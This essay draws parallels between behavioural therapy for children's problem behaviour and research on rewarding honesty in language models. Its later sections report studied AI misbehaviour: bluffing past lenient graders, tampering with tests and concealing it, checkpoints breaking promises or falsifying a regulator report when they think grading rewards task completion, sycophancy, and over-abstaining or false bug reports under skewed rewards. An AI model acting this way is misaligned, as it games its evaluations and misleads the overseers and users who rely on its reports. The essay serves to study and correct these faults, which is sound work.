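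In one condition of *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent*, therapists stayed near a boy but did not interact with him except to block self-injury. In the attention condition, they also gave him 30 seconds of tickles, back scratches and lively talk each time he injured himself. The conditions were otherwise the same, so if he injured himself more in the attention condition, the attention was the likely reason.

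The same behaviour often serves several purposes. In *Telehealth-enabled behavioral treatment for problem behaviors in boys with fragile X syndrome*, a trial with boys who had an inherited developmental condition, 28 of 30 participants had problem behaviour with more than one function. A boy's scream might bring him company in the morning and end a lesson in the afternoon, so an adult who always treated it as a bid for attention would often be wrong.

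### Teaching a clearer request

Edward Carr and Mark Durand introduced functional communication training in 1985 with four children who disrupted lessons. Some did so when the work was hard, and others when adults gave them little attention. They taught the children to ask "Am I doing good work?", which brought praise, or to say "I don't understand", which brought help. Disruption fell when a child learned the phrase that brought what disruption had brought before, but not when the child learned the other phrase, so learning to speak politely cannot explain the improvement.

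Therapists usually start by prompting the child to make a request, which may be a word, a sign or a card the child hands over. They respond to every request, gradually withdraw the prompts, and stop rewarding the old behaviour. The prompts matter because a child who never asks cannot learn that asking works. The hungry sparrows had the same problem until researchers fed them for any posture.

Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, examined 25 consecutive treatments of 20 people aged 2 to 19 at a specialist clinic with trained staff. The training reduced destructive behaviour by 92 per cent on average when therapists also stopped rewarding that behaviour. A review of 26 studies in which parents did the training, summarised in *The effectiveness of parent training for children with autism spectrum disorder*,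 also found that problem behaviour fell, and that the improvement sometimes lasted and carried over to new settings. But few of the studies reported how closely parents followed the procedure or whether they kept using it.

Therapists have less evidence about the best way to teach the request. Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues (2026) reviewed teaching methods in *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands* because they knew of no earlier research comparing how people teach these replacement requests with how they teach ordinary ones.

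Teaching a new request may not be enough if the old behaviour still works. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* describes 11 cases in which the request and the problem behaviour received the same response. Problem behaviour did not fall by as much as 90 per cent in any of them, and on average it rose by 17.4 per cent. When withholding the response to problem behaviour would be unsafe, an adult can still respond to the request for longer or in a better way. Differential responsiveness in infant care is a similar compromise, because the parent delays responding only to mild fussing.

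### When the request stops working

No parent can respond to every request, and children who have learned to ask may ask very often or at bad moments. Therapists therefore introduce periods when asking does not work, mark them with a signal to the child, and gradually lengthen them. The old behaviour often comes back, which psychologists call resurgence.

Briggs and colleagues found resurgence in 19 of the 25 treatments, including three of the four in which the behaviour had earned attention alone. In the steps where resurgence happened, the highest rate of destructive behaviour rose on average from 13 to 66 per cent of its level before treatment. They counted a step as resurgence if any of its first three sessions had a higher rate of destructive behaviour than all of the last five sessions before it, so ordinary variation may account for some of the smaller increases. Still, 88 per cent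 of the treatments reached the planned periods without a response while destructive behaviour stayed low.

The return can also be accidental. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* gives the example of a child who asks for a tablet when its battery is flat. According to *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”*, several studies show that caregivers can help prevent a brief lapse from becoming a full relapse, but few have looked at how to help them keep going.

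The principle is to keep meeting the need but reward a different signal. This makes the signal safer and clearer, but not necessarily accurate, because a child can ask for attention all day whether or not anything is wrong. To reward accuracy, the person responding also has to check whether the signal matches the learner's actual state. This check is sometimes possible with a language model.

### Scores that reward admitted doubt

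Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, which rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this kind of scoring in nine of the ten popular tests they examined. They proposed adding a penalty for mistakes and stating it in the question. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, with these scores:

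- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −*t*/(1 − *t*)

If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. One with a 70 per cent chance earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so "I don't know" is better. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

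Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of 60 of them and a 30 per cent chance on each of the other 40.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score when errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 | −36 |
| Answer only above 75% confidence | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 36 |

A developer who relies on the usual score will choose the first strategy, although it produces more than five times as many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

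The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent version in which a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 75 per cent of a point. Both versions give the model the rule, so it can guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would be dangerous, as with the load limit of a lift.

Here answers are checked against a key, and as long as the key is right, a model cannot gain by bluffing. It cannot gain by being too cautious either, since declining a question it has a 90 per cent chance of getting right loses it 0.6 points on average. An unreliable grader can make bluffing worthwhile. Some tests use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a bluff. If a grader passes a fifth of wrong answers, an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right has a 76 per cent chance of being marked right, which is enough for the model to gain on average by giving it. *The Impossibility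 of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, unless the model learns how the grader makes mistakes.

A model also needs a good estimate of its own chances of being right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy in four models was 16 to 27 percentage points for confidence stated in words, but only 3 to 11 for estimates that researchers derived from the models' probabilities and then adjusted. Such adjustments may not carry over to new questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted its adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another without refitting, and it warns that the method offers no guarantee after such a change.

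### How much to pay for bad news

The size of the reward matters as well as what earns it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether short programs contained a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which always earned a reward, even for a buggy program, because that answer wasn't checked.

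Suppose answering "correct" earns a reward of *b*, a confirmed bug earns *r*, and the model's bug reports are confirmed with probability *p*. Reporting a bug earns more on average when *pr* is greater than *b*. One model started with *p* = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing with "correct". This rule worked well in bug-finding, a logic task and school maths. No run above the threshold ended in bluffing, although some moved towards it early on.

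Rewarding bug reports far above the threshold caused the opposite fault. When a bug report earned three times as much as the bluff on average, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They had learned to report bugs even when there were none, much as a baby might learn to call for company when it needs nothing.

Bottman and Oblomkov also compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded bad news at random, with the same average reward at the start. In one set of runs on the logic task, just below the threshold, all four models trained with the checker recovered from an early decline and gave the honest verdict 68 to 85 per cent of the time. All four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. The checker gave a model more reward as it got better at proving its verdicts, whereas the lottery's reward didn't depend on the quality of the proofs.

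They then tried giving a large reward for honest verdicts before reducing it, much as therapists reward every request before they start responding less often. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67 per cent honest in three runs. Models given the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and recovered to no more than 47 per cent. The children's old behaviour often returned when their requests were rewarded less, so a developer would still need to watch for relapse.

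In the school maths task, the model was rewarded for saying "I don't know". It was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered, but it learned to stop answering when the reward for abstaining was too large. The threshold rule carries the same risk if developers use it as a training reward. If declining earns 0.75 of a point, a model that is right on 70 per cent of all questions might learn to decline every question, including those it would almost always get right.

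### Confessions

Many faults are harder to check than a wrong answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) describes a method for these cases. After the model finishes its main answer, it is asked to report separately on whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. Another model judges the report, which is rewarded only for honesty. The report does not affect the reward for the main answer.

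Suppose a model makes a failing program pass by tampering with the tests, then reports on what it did. If one score covered both the program and the report, the model could lose its reward for the program by admitting the tampering. With separate scores, it keeps that reward either way and can earn a second one by admitting the tampering. If the judge catches a fifth of false reports and accepts every true one, a false report earns 0.8 on average and a true one earns 1. But if the judge also rejects a third of true reports, a true report earns only 0.67 on average, and training will favour false ones.

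Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it in situations unlike its training, including some that could lead it to invent facts or exploit a faulty test. It often admitted what it had done, and the training made its reports modestly more honest. Averaged across the tests, it misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of all cases. Because these include cases with no misbehaviour, the share of misbehaviour that went unadmitted was higher.

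A model cannot confess a mistake it has not detected, which is how OpenAI explained many of the missing confessions. Confession training also does not correct the original fault, because the tampering still earns its reward. Children's problem behaviour did not improve when it earned as much reward as the new request, which suggests that the model's fault will not go away by itself. However, developers could use confessions to identify which rewards to fix.

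The honesty may also last only while the model expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints they studied broke promises much more often if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. They found a similar gap in a second test, where a model could avoid a bad outcome only by falsifying a report to regulators. A model that confesses reliably in training might therefore stop if it concludes that nobody is scoring its confessions.

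### Admissions that nobody rewards

Developers cannot write a separate reward for every useful habit. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to admissions of failure when the reward ignores them. They took a small model that already tended to admit failure and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions.

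The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the puzzle, solving between 34 and 49 per cent. But when they failed, one admitted it 26 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. Ten admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often. Rewarding success alone therefore left the rate of admissions largely to chance, and even tiny rounding differences in the computation could change it. It did not steadily suppress admissions, although evidence that models under-report trouble gave reason to fear it would.

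Rewarding admissions directly can restore them, but Feng and colleagues found that this works only while the model still produces some. A therapist handles the same problem by prompting the response, and the nearest equivalent for a model is a set of examples to imitate. The dataset in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) has 770 short conversations in which a user asks whether the previous answer was true. In half of them the answer was false and the model admits it, and in the other half the answer was true and the model says so. A model trained only on the false answers and their admissions could learn to confess every time.

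Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, but only on failed attempts. This cut the standard deviation of admission rates across runs from 0.189 to 0.089, though the models solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures, and silent failures fell from 21 to 2 per cent, with no loss of skill.

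The penalty works without anyone checking whether a particular admission is true, so it takes little effort to apply and leaves no judge to fool. But it can only preserve the starting model's behavior, so if that model hid its failures, the penalty would help keep them hidden. The effect on consistency also appeared in a second task, finding the shortest path through a network, but both tasks are much simpler than summarizing a week's work.

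### Taking agreement out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues proposed a correction for the sycophancy that training on approval can add. When a user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount, *λ*, from the reward of any answer that agrees with it. In the earlier notation, where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the averages of exp(*r*/*β*) for agreeing answers and for the rest, the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from rising is

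*λ* = *β* × ln(*M*₁/*M*₀)

or zero if *M*₁ is no larger than *M*₀. In the example about muscle and fat, agreement had a reward advantage of about 0.41, so *λ* is also 0.41. The penalty cancels the advantage exactly, and the model goes on agreeing 30 per cent of the time however strong the optimisation.

The proof shows that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, so the model keeps most of what it learned from people's other preferences. The correction does not remove the 30 per cent that was there at the start, which would require a larger penalty. Calculating *λ* for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief.

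To penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong, the developer has to know that the user is wrong and needs a program that detects agreement. If the developer misjudges who is wrong, the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The program can miss agreement when a model endorses a belief softly, for instance by listing only the facts that support it. Training would then favour answers that agree without being detected. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they did not test the penalty by training a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

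### Training models to hold their ground

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that the most obvious remedy, removing sycophantic examples from the training data, may not work. The preferred and rejected answers in such data often come from two other models. The new model became more sycophantic when the preferred answers came from the more sycophantic of the two, even though no single example showed sycophantic agreement. Filtering did not help much unless the researchers discarded a large part of the data.

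Developers can also train a model to keep correct answers when a user objects. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether this makes models stubborn. They measured how often four open models gave up a correct answer when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer when shown real evidence. They then trained each model to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

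| Question set | Yielding, trained to resist | Updating on evidence, trained to resist | Yielding, trained on both | Updating on evidence, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training to resist pressure worked as intended on the first two sets. On fact-checking, however, the model's acceptance of evidence fell more than its resistance to pressure rose. Training on both goals mostly fixed this for Llama-3.1, but the model yielded more than before on the maths problems. For the other models, too, joint training failed to improve both on some sets. Qwen3, which had initially yielded least, yielded more on all four sets after training to resist.

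Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may have arisen because training acted on a general readiness to change answers. The parts of the network that were active when a model gave in to pressure overlapped substantially with those active when it accepted evidence. The researchers scored the results against an answer key, so the models could not benefit from looking principled. However, the researchers tested each model on new questions from the same sets, so the trial does not show whether resistance learned on trivia would carry over to, say, a conversation with a user who defends a bad business plan.

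Other ways of suppressing sycophancy can also go too far. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested an intervention that altered a model's internal activity to make it less agreeable. When users wrote in a neutral style, the model had agreed with false claims only 5 per cent of the time, so there was little to fix. But the intervention cut its agreement with correct but difficult facts by 30 per cent. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that instructing models not to be sycophantic made them up to 6.5 percentage points less likely to switch from a right answer to the user's wrong one, but sometimes led them to replace right answers with expressions of uncertainty.

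Better training data may prevent some of this. In the examples in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the preferred answer corrects the user when they are wrong and agrees when they are right. A model that always agreed or always disagreed would therefore do badly on one of these two kinds of example.

The length of the reply matters too. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that have to answer briefly seem to have a single tendency to change their answers, so suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. When models have room to reason, sycophancy and self-correction become separate tendencies. An objection from the user then leads to more corrections than mistakes, so a model that never changed its answer after an objection would lose more right answers than it saved.
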